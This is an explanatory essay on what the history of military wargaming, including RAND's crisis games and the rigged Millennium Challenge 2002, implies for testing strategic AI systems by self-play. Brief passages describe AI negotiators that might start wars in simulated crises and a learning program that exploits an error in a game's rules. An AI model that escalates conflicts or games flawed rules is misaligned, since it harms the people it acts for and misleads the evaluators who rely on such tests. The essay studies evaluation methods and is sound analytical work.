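# What wargaming history shows about testing strategic AI by self-play

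## What are wargames and self-play, and why compare them?

A wargame is a model or simulation of warfare that involves no real forces, and in which events shape, and are shaped by, the decisions of players on opposing sides. Rubel (2006) takes this definition from the analyst Peter Perla in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. In *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, Caffrey (2000) writes that the deciding factor is usually whether there is a thinking opponent. An army that practises loading its trucks is holding an exercise rather than a wargame, because nobody is trying to stop the trucks.

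The modern wargame comes from Prussia. In 1811 Baron von Reisswitz, a civil official in Breslau, built a tabletop model of real terrain, with blocks for military units. Players gave their orders to an umpire, who moved the blocks, worked out casualties with tables and dice, and told each player only what a commander in that position would know. His son moved the game onto ordinary maps in 1824, and the Prussian chief of staff soon ordered every garrison to play it.

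### One turn of play

Suppose a navy sets up a wargame in three rooms. Blue, the sponsor's side, is in the first room and has to bring a supply convoy to an island. Red, the opposing side, is in the second and has to stop it. The third room holds control, the staff who run the game and rule on results. Blue orders the convoy to sail at night with two frigates in front. Red cannot see that order and sends a submarine to wait in the strait. An umpire in the control room plots both sides' orders on a chart, sees that the convoy and submarine will meet at about three in the morning, and has to decide what happens.

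Deciding the result of a move is called adjudication. In the rigid method, the umpire follows fixed rules. For example, a table gives the submarine a 20 per cent chance of a hit, someone rolls a two on a ten-sided die, which counts as a hit, and Blue loses a transport. In free adjudication, the umpire, perhaps a former submariner, uses their own judgement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) adds a semi-rigid method, in which the umpire may overrule the dice, and a consensual method, in which players and umpires agree on the outcome. Once the outcome is settled, Control tells Blue that it has lost a transport, but not where the submarine went, and starts the next turn.

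In free play, each side may do anything the rules allow, and nobody has fixed the outcome in advance. Red could ignore the strait and mine the island's harbour, and control would have to deal with it. In a scripted game, control decides beforehand that some event will occur. If the sponsor wants to study how Blue unloads ships under fire, the convoy has to arrive, whatever the submarine does. Rubel describes umpires who start with the situation the game needs next, then work out what must have happened at sea to produce it. He thinks this is legitimate for many purposes, since such a game can still expose a flaw in a plan, but useless for finding out who would win.

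How much harm a script does therefore depends on what the game is for. Some games train people, while others, which professionals call analytic, are meant to answer a question. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, players in training games learn through their own decisions, while in analytic games the sponsor learns from those decisions. A script that guarantees an ambush is a good way to teach a young officer, but in an analytic game about whether ambushes are likely, the result would only repeat what the script assumed.

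The two purposes are easy to confuse after the fact. Rubel imagines two games in which several warships of the same type are sunk. In one, the umpires were testing how well that type of ship defends itself. In the other, they sank the ships deliberately to see how headquarters would handle the reports. An analyst who added up the losses from both games would conclude that the ship has a weakness, but the losses in the second game are not evidence of one.

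### Self-play

A strategic AI is an AI system that chooses its actions in view of what other agents will do. Examples include a poker program and a language model playing a head of state, but not a program that reads X-rays. Self-play means training or testing such a system by having it play copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term in much the same way, but others use it loosely. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of methods related to those in the Go program AlphaGo, attributes some of the confusion to the lack of an accepted definition. It mentions many authors who claim self-play even though no version of their system learns from playing another.

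Self-play training is a loop. The system starts with a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each situation and may be random at first. The trainer freezes one copy of the policy and has a second copy play against it many times, adjusting the second so that it wins more often. The improved copy joins a pool of past versions, the trainer draws the next opponent from that pool, and the loop repeats. The trainer uses a pool because a learner that plays only against its latest version tends to overfit to that opponent and forget how to beat older ones, a well-known problem that *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had to address when training drones to catch other drones.

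The loop needs no human opponent, and it has produced some very strong players. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, traces the method from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which applied it to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Language models are now trained this way too. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems and another copy solves them. Its developers reported that the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

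When self-play is used as a test, the system does not learn. An experimenter has copies of a finished system play both sides of a game and records their moves. Programs for Go, poker and StarCraft provide evidence on whether training through self-play prepares a system for unfamiliar opponents. Crisis simulations played by language models provide evidence on whether a model's behavior against a copy of itself predicts its behavior elsewhere. (Strictly, a match between two different models is not self-play, though the experimenter has still picked both players.) Military wargames involve no machine learning, but they too can be divided into those used for training and those used for analysis, and the analytic ones are the closer precedent for testing an AI system.

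The kind of game the system plays also matters. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one side gains exactly what the other loses.

In a general-sum game, one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, so both sides can gain or both can lose. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects serve seven years each if both confess, but only two years each if both lie.

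A nuclear crisis, like most bargaining, is general-sum, because there are outcomes that both governments would much prefer to others. The editors who introduced Caffrey's article described war as zero-sum, which fits a fight over one hill better than it fits a nuclear crisis. A good record in zero-sum games such as Go or StarCraft is therefore evidence from a different kind of game than the one a crisis simulation represents.

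### An opponent that the tester supplies

Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian general staff in the mid-nineteenth century, used to take War College students to a real invasion route into Prussia, where the group agreed on a plan of defence, according to Caffrey. Moltke then split the officers by rank into two equal teams, one to invade and one to defend, and had them play out the plan on a map. He believed that if a plan held up against some of his cleverest strategists, it would probably hold up against any enemy's.

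This is very nearly self-play with people, because the same college had trained both teams and they had just settled the plan together. Moltke's inference is good if the enemy thinks like a Prussian staff officer, whether more or less skilled. It is little help in predicting an enemy who would try something no Prussian staff officer would consider, because neither team would have tried it in the game.

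In every method discussed so far, the real adversary is absent, so the tester supplies another one. William McCarty Little, who brought wargaming to the US Naval War College, said the power of the game came from "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". The rivalry is real, but the enemy is a colleague chosen by the people who organised the game. There is no separate Red in what *War Gamers' Handbook*, by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, calls a one-sided game, and control or nature provides the opposition. Self-play departs furthest from a real adversary because the system being tested is also the opponent.

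A novel adversary is an opponent whose strategy the system did not encounter in training and the test designers did not expect. What would a simulation have to show before anyone should trust its results about such an opponent?

Suppose a developer runs an AI negotiator against copies of itself in a thousand imaginary border crises, and no game ends in war. The developer can conclude that the negotiator does not start wars only if war was at least possible in the games. If the rules, the instructions to the model or the adjudicator made an attack pointless, the peace was a result of the game's design. The developer can check this by changing the rules, instructions and adjudicator and seeing whether the games still end peacefully.

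The result would also have to hold against opponents that the developer neither built nor thought of, because a copy of a cautious negotiator is also cautious. Some of those opponents should try hard to do damage. Game theorists call the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent the best response to it. They measure the opponent's exploitability by how much that strategy can gain beyond the value of the game, and the gains seen in a thousand games against a copy may fall far short of that figure. It would be better still if the developer wrote down a prediction before the negotiator met an outsider, then compared it with what happened. The negotiator could fail any of these checks, and without any of them, a claim about novel adversaries rests on the developer's choice of opponent.

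The opposite finding needs much less support. If the negotiator attacks in even one of the thousand games, the developer has learned that it can attack, even though its opponent was a copy. The exception is a game artefact, a result caused by a defect or simplification in the game rather than by the situation it represents, such as a mistake in the rules that lets a player attack without losing anything. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly warns its staff that human games can illustrate that something is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable.

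### Limits of the comparison

Panda and Reddie (2026), who run wargames on nuclear crises, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error. In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, while a game between language models yields data about language models. NATO Allied Command Transformation likewise says that when an automated system makes the decisions, the event is computer-assisted analysis and "not a wargame". The more careful name is AI-run simulation, a simulated conflict in which AI systems fill some or all of the players' seats and sometimes the control team's role.

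The objection seems right as a warning to anyone who hopes to learn how human leaders behave by studying language models. It has less force against a developer who wants to know how the model itself behaves. But it does limit which lessons carry over from two centuries of military wargaming. Lessons about the psychology of human players can't safely be applied to models. Rubel observes that players take more risks than they would with real lives at stake, and that Red players may stop trying if control overrules them too often. A language model may have neither fault, and may have others that human players don't. The two methods do share a setup in which somebody chooses the opponent, writes the rules and judges the results.

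The other big difference is that human games are hard to repeat, and some are very expensive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, asked 42 defence organisations what they had spent on wargames in the fiscal years 2017 to 2021. The 35 that supplied figures reported a total of at least $279 million, according to GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD’s Wargaming Efforts* (2023), and the auditors treated that total as an unreliable minimum. One Navy logistics game in 2022 had more than 200 participants. Other games need only a few people and an afternoon, but Rubel notes that most wargames happen once, and luck can decide a single game. He recalls a classroom game at the Naval War College in which a small Red force heavily defeated a larger Blue fleet after five hits in a row. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player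 complained. Each hit had the same 20% chance as the submarine's shot in the strait, so the chance of five in a row was about three in ten thousand.

An experimenter can run the same crisis thousands of times with language models and recognize a fluke, but not every study runs that many games. The study that prompted Panda and Reddie's article, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, had only 21 match-ups between three models.

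More runs would reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of the choice of opponent. Rubel describes a large military organisation that once tried to pool the findings of many wargames, giving more weight to those that came up most often. The same senior experts attended game after game and made much the same comments at each, so their opinions were counted repeatedly. Running a thousand games between copies of one model risks the same error, because a result that recurs may only reflect that model's tendencies.

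## What can a game show that its designers did not put into it?

In 1964 three people at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up by the US Air Force, argued about this question through the internal mail. Robert Levine doubted that crisis games were much use for research, while Thomas Schelling, an economist, and William Jones defended them. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine felt the issues were still relevant in 1991 and republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

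They were arguing about free-form games, which Schelling had developed at RAND in the mid-1950s with some help from Jones. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) describes the usual procedure. Two teams sit in separate rooms and play the leaders of two countries. Control gives each team a written account of a crisis set six months to two years in the future. The teams debate for three or four hours, then write down their orders and any messages to the other side. Control reads both papers, decides what would have happened next, and writes each team a new account containing only what its government would know. Most games run for three or four rounds.

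### The RAND exchange

Levine complained that these games ran on "ersatz history" and "ersatz people". The scenarios were far from present events, and the players did not resemble the leaders they stood in for, so any hypothesis from a game carried both distortions. He had some reason to worry about the players. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that in RAND's first political-military games, mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and social scientists held back. Levine also thought that players would come to find the crisis they had played probable, because other possible crises never became as real to them. And he expected that officials would often read a game result as a confirmed conclusion about policy if a report's wording allowed it.

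Schelling replied that a game can do something no other method can because it has at least two separate decision centres. Neither hears the other plan and argue, has all of the other's intelligence, or can directly find out everything the other has decided. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) quotes Schelling's list of what this arrangement generates, which includes misperception, bargaining, dares and intimidation. An analyst working alone can't generate them. If he writes a scenario in which Blue moves its ships as a warning, he knows that it is a warning, so he can't genuinely mistake it for the start of an attack when he decides how Red responds. A separate Red team knows only that the ships have moved, so it could make that mistake.

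He compared this to a drawing with a face hidden in it. The artist cannot judge how hard the face is to find, because he put it there and cannot stop seeing it, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else.

This seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem of ersatz people. If a RAND analyst spots the face in ten seconds, the artist learns how obvious it is to RAND analysts, but may have wanted to know how obvious it is to Soviet generals. *Dissent* magazine printed a similar complaint about Schelling's own experiments. According to *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, his subjects were so alike in culture that he had built into the experiments what he needed to demonstrate.

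Jones wrote that a designer could invent the history for a perfectly plausible scenario three or four years ahead by starting from today's newspapers and adding only tomorrow's equipment. He thought the Arab-Israeli dispute and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably still exist in 1970. He admitted that the method was imperfect, but he could think of worse ones, such as refighting the last war. His examples held up well, since Israel and its neighbours fought in 1967 and 1973, and Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974. However, the method assumes that present quarrels will continue, so it is weakest where the future differs most from the present.

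Nobody in the exchange really resolved Levine's worry about evidence. Schelling replied that all analytical methods are dangerous and that games are not much worse than the others. Twenty-one years later Jones, who still defended games, wrote that findings from free-form games are "suggestive only" and need checking against knowledge of the real world.

### Indicative knowledge

Rubel calls the knowledge gained from a wargame "indicative", meaning that at its best a game can indicate what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects. An engineer with good measurements and sound materials can be very confident in the calculations for a bridge. A pollster has to allow for sampling error, and a game theorist's answer depends on how much freedom the opponent has. The results of a wargame depend on all of these things and on every other factor that matters in war, including the ones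 the designers left out.

A veteran of the early crisis games told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that he had learned from them that a prompt response often mattered more than a large one. A platoon might be enough to confront the Soviets if it arrived within 24 hours, but a later response needed a company, and a still later one needed more. This lesson is a good example of how indicative knowledge can be useful, because it draws attention to a relationship that planners might have missed. It doesn't establish that a platoon would have stopped the Soviets, since in a free-form game the control team decides how the Soviets' neighbours, allies and subordinates react.

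Some findings are firmer than this. Rubel mentions a game in which the US armed services discovered that none of them had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. In another, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster rather than wait for it to arrive. These facts were true outside the game, and the designers did not have to invent them. Somebody in the room knew the federal procedure, and the services presumably knew their own budgets, but the participants did not combine what they knew until they played the game. Ellison and Shepherd (2025) similarly treat a wargame as an immersive thought experiment that draws on what its human players already know.

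A game can also produce false knowledge, and Rubel's examples of game artefacts show how easily this happens. An umpire who looks up a result in the wrong weapons table taints every decision the players make afterwards. A faulty display that puts a Red unit far from its true position does the same, and Control can't excuse it as the fog of war unless the designers had provided for that kind of error. A wrong guess by Blue because its scouts saw nothing is not an artefact, since a real commander could make the same mistake. The end of the game also distorts play, because players know that nothing follows the last move and so have little reason to save anything.

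An artefact of a game's design can look very much like a discovery. Rubel watched the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, in which Blue had to act fast in the first exchanges to avoid catastrophic losses. Control had a small group of experts play the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. Their quick, aggressive decisions let Blue's commanders strike first and win a smashing victory. The official judgement afterwards was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel thinks the unrealistic leadership invalidated that judgement. The directors had removed the political delays that might have made fast command at lower levels useless.

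### Five kinds of indeterminacy

Rubel uses a scale from John Hanley, a former submarine officer and naval analyst, to sort out which questions a game can answer. Hanley calls what is unknown about a problem its indeterminacy and distinguishes five kinds. The table applies them to the convoy that must get past a submarine to reach an island.

| Kind of indeterminacy | What is unknown | Example from the convoy game |
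|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing important, so calculation is enough | How long 240 nautical miles takes at 12 knots (20 hours) |
| Statistical | The starting conditions, although their odds are known | Where the submarine is tonight, if it spends three nights in ten in the strait |
| Stochastic | How a chance process will turn out | Whether a torpedo with a 20 per cent chance of a hit strikes the transport |
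| Strategic | What the opposing players will choose | Whether Red waits in the strait or mines the harbour |
| Structural | Which factors matter, and how they affect one another | Whether a neutral country that nobody put in the game will close its port to the convoy |

Hanley argues that the Pentagon's computer models of whole campaigns have to treat every kind of uncertainty as if it were statistical. The programmers settle the commanders' decisions in advance, and the computer calculates how the fighting turns out. He reports that models predicted 30,000 US casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, but there were roughly 300. If the mistake was in the assumptions, running such a model more times would only have made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

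Play is much better suited to strategic indeterminacy. Suppose Blue can sail through a strait or take a longer route through open water, and Red's submarine can wait on either route. If they meet, the submarine has a 20 per cent chance of a hit in the strait and a 10 per cent chance on the longer route. If they choose different routes, nothing happens.

If Red's submarine always waits in the strait, where its shot is better, Blue will always take the longer route. Let *p* be the probability that Blue uses the strait. Red's chance of a hit is then 0.2*p* if it waits in the strait and 0.1(1 − *p*) if it waits on the longer route. Blue does best by making the two equal, which gives *p* = 1/3 and an average of one hit in fifteen voyages. The same calculation for Red puts the submarine in the strait only one night in three, so it should spend most nights on the longer route, where its shot is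 worse. Nobody wrote this strategy into the rules, but two learning programs could discover it by playing each other.

If the 10 per cent was a bad guess and the true figure is 40, the advice reverses, and each side should choose the strait two nights in three. A million games played with the old figure would never have revealed this. The neutral port is a harder case because the rules contain no number to correct.

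Hanley also credits wargames with dealing with structural indeterminacy. He has spent much of his career on wargames and is hardly a neutral judge, but he has a point about games with human players. Players can question an umpire's ruling or ask for information that the designers forgot. If a Blue officer knows that the neutral country has closed its ports before, she can bring it up, and control has to decide what the neutral country does. The game then includes something its rules didn't cover, but only because somebody brought in knowledge from outside.

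Jones's advice to game directors makes a game less likely to show something its designers did not put into it. He writes that Control should settle uncertain outcomes by what is plausible and what suits the purpose of the study, and that players are more likely to find a development plausible if they have already considered it. He also limits scenarios to two years, partly to keep the problems from becoming unfamiliar to the players. These are sensible ways to keep busy experts interested, but they also filter out developments that nobody involved has thought of.

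In 1962, RAND ran SAFE six times, a two-sided game in which players planned American and Soviet forces over ten years. In a later RAND study, *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, Brown and Paxson (1975) compared the forces that the players built with those that the two countries actually acquired. The main reasons for the differences included changes of policy and new technology that nobody had foreseen. Playing the game six times had not revealed these developments, which none of the players knew about. RAND had meant SAFE for orientation and not for forecasting, so the game did not fail at its intended purpose by missing them.

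### Two copies in two rooms

Suppose a developer has two copies of an AI negotiator play the governments on either side of a disputed border. Each copy has its own briefing and notes. The game program passes between them only messages and the troop movements each government could observe.

Schelling's definition is about who knows what, and by that standard the copies are two separate decision centres. They may be better separated than the players at RAND, whom Jones had to forbid to discuss the game outside their rooms. Unlike the artist, the developer can also start a fresh copy that has never seen the drawing. Missing information can therefore still cause misunderstandings. If Blue's briefing omits Red's yearly autumn exercise near the border, the Blue copy may mistake the exercise for an invasion, and the developer will learn something from the mistake.

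But Schelling didn't need to specify that the two rooms should contain different people, because with human players they always do. Two copies of a model have the same dispositions even when they have different information. If the Red copy pulls a brigade back twenty kilometres as a friendly gesture, the Blue copy will probably read it that way, because it would have meant the same thing by that move. A human general might suspect that Red was clearing the ground for artillery. The developer learns only how obvious the gesture is to this model, and would need a different player as Blue to learn how anyone else might read it. If the model's words are chosen with some randomness, its replies vary between runs, but all the variation comes from the same dispositions.

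Shared dispositions also weaken one of the main arguments for having an opponent. Hanley quotes the philosophers Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher, who wrote that an astute opponent will soon punish a player for overlooking an essential factor. Rubel told Hanley that this holds only if the umpires have not overlooked the factor too. When one model plays Blue, Red and the umpire, all three are likely to overlook the same things.

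Copies of the same model also have little new information to exchange. Jones wanted every team to include at least one person who understood military operations and one who understood diplomacy, and hoped their discussions would reveal interactions that no single specialist had foreseen. Two copies of a model may contain a great deal of information about both subjects, but it is the same information, except for what is in their briefings.

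The developer could instruct one copy to be aggressive or to think like a particular government. The two sides would then behave differently, but the developer would have chosen the difference. RAND faced the same problem with computer-played leaders in the 1980s. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, describe starting from an "image" of how Soviet or American leaders decide and turning it into a program. A simulated Soviet leader built this way might surprise an American player, but only by doing something that followed from an American analyst's image of the Soviets.

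The game can still provide evidence about the model, which may be exactly what the developer wants. Some human games have a similar aim. *Diagnosing Strategic Miscalculation with epistemic Wargaming* (2026) sets out a method in which the designers fix the causes and constraints of the situation, and these hold whatever the players believe. The purpose is to see which contests the players watch and which they let proceed unwatched. A developer could use the border game in the same way, to see what the negotiator tends to neglect, without pretending that the border is real.

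### Can search surprise the designers?

An obvious objection is that people who write the rules of a game do not know everything that follows from them, so a program that searches thoroughly can surprise them without any information from outside the game.

The number of possibilities grows very quickly with the size of the forces. Hanley takes a calculation from the mathematician Bernard Koopman, in which any unit on one side may attack any unit on the other and each attack may succeed or fail. With *m* units against *n*, this gives 2^(4*mn*) possible states of the battle. For three units on each side, that is 2^36, or about 69 billion. Hanley says that a computer the size of the universe, with processors as small as protons, could run for longer than the universe has existed without getting through all the states of a battle between two forces of twelve units.

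No designer foresees all of that, and self-taught programs have surprised experts. The submarine that prefers the worse hunting ground is a small example of this. A simulation can therefore reveal consequences of its designers' beliefs that they had never worked out.

Those consequences may not hold outside the game. The rules of Go define the game completely, so a discovery about what follows from them is a discovery about Go. Hanley similarly notes that the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best humans at finite games with well-specified rules. The rules of the convoy game, however, are somebody's estimate of what happens at sea, and a surprising strategy may depend on an error in that estimate.

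Thorough search makes this problem worse. Suppose a clerk types 80 per cent instead of 8 for the chance that a certain mine sinks a ship. Human players who follow naval doctrine might never lay that mine, in which case the error does no harm. A program that learns by playing a million games will very probably discover how effective the mine is and lay little else. Its strategy will be new to the designers and will keep winning, but only because of the typing error. Another million games would not expose the error, though someone who knows about mines could spot it in a minute.

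The objection also applies mainly to self-play used for training. When a developer tests a finished negotiator against a copy of itself, usually nothing in the procedure pushes Red to search for the move that would hurt Blue most.

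## How have wargames been rigged?

With human players, a sponsor can ask Red's commander to look for the move that would hurt Blue most. US Joint Forces Command did this in Millennium Challenge 2002, and its Red commander found such a move within days. Control then restored most of what Blue had lost and restricted what Red could do next. Anderson and Dilegge, who both served on red teams connected with the event, write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that teachers have used it ever since as an example of how not to run a wargame.

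Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from 24 July to 15 August, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people, at nine sites with live forces and 17 with simulations. In its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, U.S. Joint Forces Command called it the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. The command's job was to develop ways for the army, navy, air force and marines to fight together.

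The command wanted to test the concept of rapid decisive operations, in which US forces would win quickly by attacking an enemy's will and ability to act, without wearing down its whole army. Myers (2002), in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, lists three innovations meant to make this possible. A permanent headquarters staff would be ready before a crisis began. An "operational net assessment" would analyse the enemy's politics, economy and armed forces as one connected system. "Effects-based operations" would then combine diplomacy, information, economic pressure and force to change what the enemy did. The hypothesis was that these innovations would let the US force of 2007 carry out rapid decisive operations "against a determined 2007 enemy".

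Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, played that enemy, a rogue general who controlled the south of a Middle Eastern country. Before the start, General William Kernan, who headed the command, told reporters that this was free play and that Van Riper had a chance to win, as Nate Jones recounts in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. The most detailed account of Red's side is Van Riper's (2002) report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, dated 12 August, three days before the event ended. The Pentagon released part of it only in 2024, eleven years after Jones requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

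Van Riper was hardly neutral, and he calls his own judgements subjective. But he rated several of his complaints as unimportant, and the command conceded the main one in its own post-mortem. It had constrained Red's play so much that the end state was scripted, which ensured a Blue victory.

### The strike on the fleet

Red was a separate decision centre, in Schelling's sense. Technicians had cut Van Riper's computers off from Blue's data, so he knew only what his own forces could detect and what the game's news channel broadcast. He hid his plans from the ambassador who played Red's head of state, and learned afterwards that the ambassador had also hidden his plans from him.

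Blue sent Red a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper had twice tried to open talks without success. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land, using about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use in the real one, and saw no reaction from Blue. When a second group of amphibious ships came through the straits early the next morning, he decided that Blue was going to attack and struck first. Couriers carried his most sensitive messages, and airfield towers signalled to pilots with lights, so Blue had very little radio traffic to intercept. By Jones's account, missiles from aircraft and commercial ships overwhelmed the fleet within ten minutes.

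Press reports at the time put Blue's losses at 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* (2002). Nate Jones puts them at 19. Control ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper reports that control based its ruling on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue the exercise.

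A retired navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare, who had judged the damage to each ship, corrected the result of the same battle in a much better way. He learned that a fault in the linked computer models had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. He removed every hit by such a missile, the most generous correction he could make for that fault, and found that Blue would have lost one fewer ship. He worked out the effect of a known error in the model, whereas Control set the losses to leave the fleet it needed.

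The officer's correction doesn't make the remaining losses realistic. Kernan described two other problems at a Pentagon briefing in September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, Kernan and Cash, 2002). The live ships had to keep to training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved the simulated fleet to match them, so ships that would normally fight from beyond the horizon were suddenly in view of the coast. The models of the ships' self-defence systems had also begun firing on simulated airliners and merchant ships, so the staff had switched them off. If Kernan was right, some of the sinkings were artefacts of the game, and nobody can say how many ships would have survived a real attack.

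The game's design probably also encouraged Red to strike first. Van Riper accepted that the control team could not let peace talks succeed, since the event needed a war. But he took Blue's refusal even to begin talks as a sign that an attack was coming. His strike is therefore weak evidence that a real general in his position would have attacked.

Regardless of how many ships sank, Red's missile strike surprised Blue's staff. An assessment dated 15 July had already noted that Red seemed to be training for a near-simultaneous missile attack on an important US ship. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, told reporters that the operational net assessment was supposed to provide that warning and that "obviously, it failed". Cash could see both sides' plans and had watched the assessment failing before Red fired. He added that Blue's commander, unlike his staff, had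 sensed the attack coming.

### What control stopped Red from doing

Van Riper listed the limits on Red and rated how much each would hamper an assessment of the command's concepts. These are some of the main limits, with a minor one for comparison.

| What control did | Reason it gave | Van Riper's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Let Blue deploy unhindered in the 17 days before play began | Blue could not revise its orders during that time | Moderate |
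| Barred Red from starting significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff to run Blue's side at night | Significant |
| Took over the direction of Red's forces on 29 July | Blue was not ready for landings that live forces had to make on schedule | Very significant |
| Refused to let Red use chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's general, then too secret for the event | Significant |
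| Told Red to surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |
| Gave Blue partners after announcing that it would have none | A partnership is not a coalition | Minor |

He also rated as minor the lack of computer models for Blue's infrastructure, and news coverage that rarely challenged Blue.

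During the 17 days before play, Red had planned to mine the approaches and fire on US ships from unidentified merchant vessels, but the game opened with a carrier group, an amphibious group and minesweepers already in the Gulf. The ban on night attacks then covered half of every day. Control rewrote the rules for those hours on 28 July and again on the 29th, when it allowed Blue's ground forces, but not Red's, to start a fight at night.

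Van Riper thought control's takeover of Red on 29 July did the most harm. Real aircraft and troops were about to carry out Blue's landings, but Blue had not destroyed enough of Red's defences to make the landings possible. The Exercise Director began bypassing Van Riper and sending orders to the officer who played his chief of staff. That day, control sent messages specifying which Red missile batteries should have their radars on so that Blue would strike them. If that did not work, control would turn the batteries off. Less than a week into the three-week event, Blue was fighting Red units that Van Riper no longer directed. Nate Jones reports that Van Riper gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser.

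Officials gave three different reasons for not allowing chemical weapons. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The Exercise Director answered that this was out of character for the general he was playing, although the profile Van Riper was working from included a willingness to do it. On 1 August control said that Blue's response would involve matters classified above the event's level. In September Kernan told reporters that the transport aircraft had been available for only 36 hours, so the troops could not wait for a contaminated landing site to clear.

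Kernan's reason is the best of the three, but it only explains why the live troops had to land on time. Control could have let them land for training while an umpire separately worked out what the sarin would have done to them.

The two surrenders on 5 August also destroyed information. Van Riper saw three possible reasons why Blue was too weak to attack all four islands. The designers might have given Red too many troops. The net assessment might have failed to direct Blue's attacks to the right places. Or the models might have kept Red units in play that Blue should already have destroyed. Any of these would have been worth knowing, but once the garrisons surrendered as ordered, nobody could find out which was true.

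### When does a constraint void the result?

The organisers had a serious defence for refloating the fleet. Congress had required them to use live forces, which were on loan for a short time because of the war in Afghanistan. About a fifth of the participating forces were in live exercises. If the fleet had stayed sunk, the landings could not have gone ahead and the command would have learned nothing about the later phases. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, told Nate Jones that the command had to run the whole event and was entitled to refloat the ships if necessary.

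Other parts of the defence are weaker. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that an experiment changes one thing at a time to see what happens, while exercises are mostly free play. That fairly describes a laboratory experiment, but Millennium Challenge involved 11 concepts, 27 joint initiatives and 46 initiatives from the separate services. Anderson and Dilegge's first rule is never to combine a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise, because nobody can untangle the variables afterwards. A spokeswoman for the command told Air & Space Forces Magazine that both sides had worked under similar constraints, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that let only Blue start a ground battle at night.

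Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, gives a sensible test. Umpires may change a result to serve another legitimate objective or to correct a gross error, provided they record what happened and why they changed it. He thinks failing to keep this record often does more harm than the change itself. By this test, control was entitled to refloat the fleet, provided it recorded that Red had sunk the ships and that everything afterwards assumed it had not. The rest of the event would then have been a reasonable study of what Blue could do if its fleet survived.

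A constraint imposed by a wargame's controllers invalidates only the conclusions that depend on what they fixed. Kernan described a raid that he had forced on Blue under bad conditions. He did not much care whether Blue won. He wanted to see how quickly the commander could plan the raid and pass on his intent, which can be tested even when the raid is scripted.

The Defense Science Board (2003), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the event's results but not its design. It judged that one of the strongest results was how quickly a small group of specialists had turned a single-service headquarters into an effective joint headquarters. That finding, too, probably holds despite the scripting, although a tougher Red might have put the staff under more strain.

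No Blue victory after 29 July could confirm the central hypothesis, because it specified a determined enemy and Blue no longer faced one. Van Riper doubted that Blue's operations were rapid or decisive even with the controllers' help. By his count, Blue took 23 days to move in enough forces and begin its offensive, and Red still held the southern mainland when the fighting stopped.

Kernan said in September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations and the net assessment needed more work. He also denied that anyone had decided the outcome beforehand. Anderson and Dilegge remember his deputy being less careful. They write that the deputy declared the concepts "validated", and that this led Van Riper to go public.

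### The Midway game

Historians often tell a similar story about the Japanese navy. From 1 to 4 May 1942, senior commanders met aboard the battleship *Yamato* to game their plan for capturing Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome ran the game and was its chief umpire. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* gives the usual account and its problems. The player commanding the American forces sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and awarded them nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki overruled the umpire and cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. A month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and a third carrier on the first day of the real battle.

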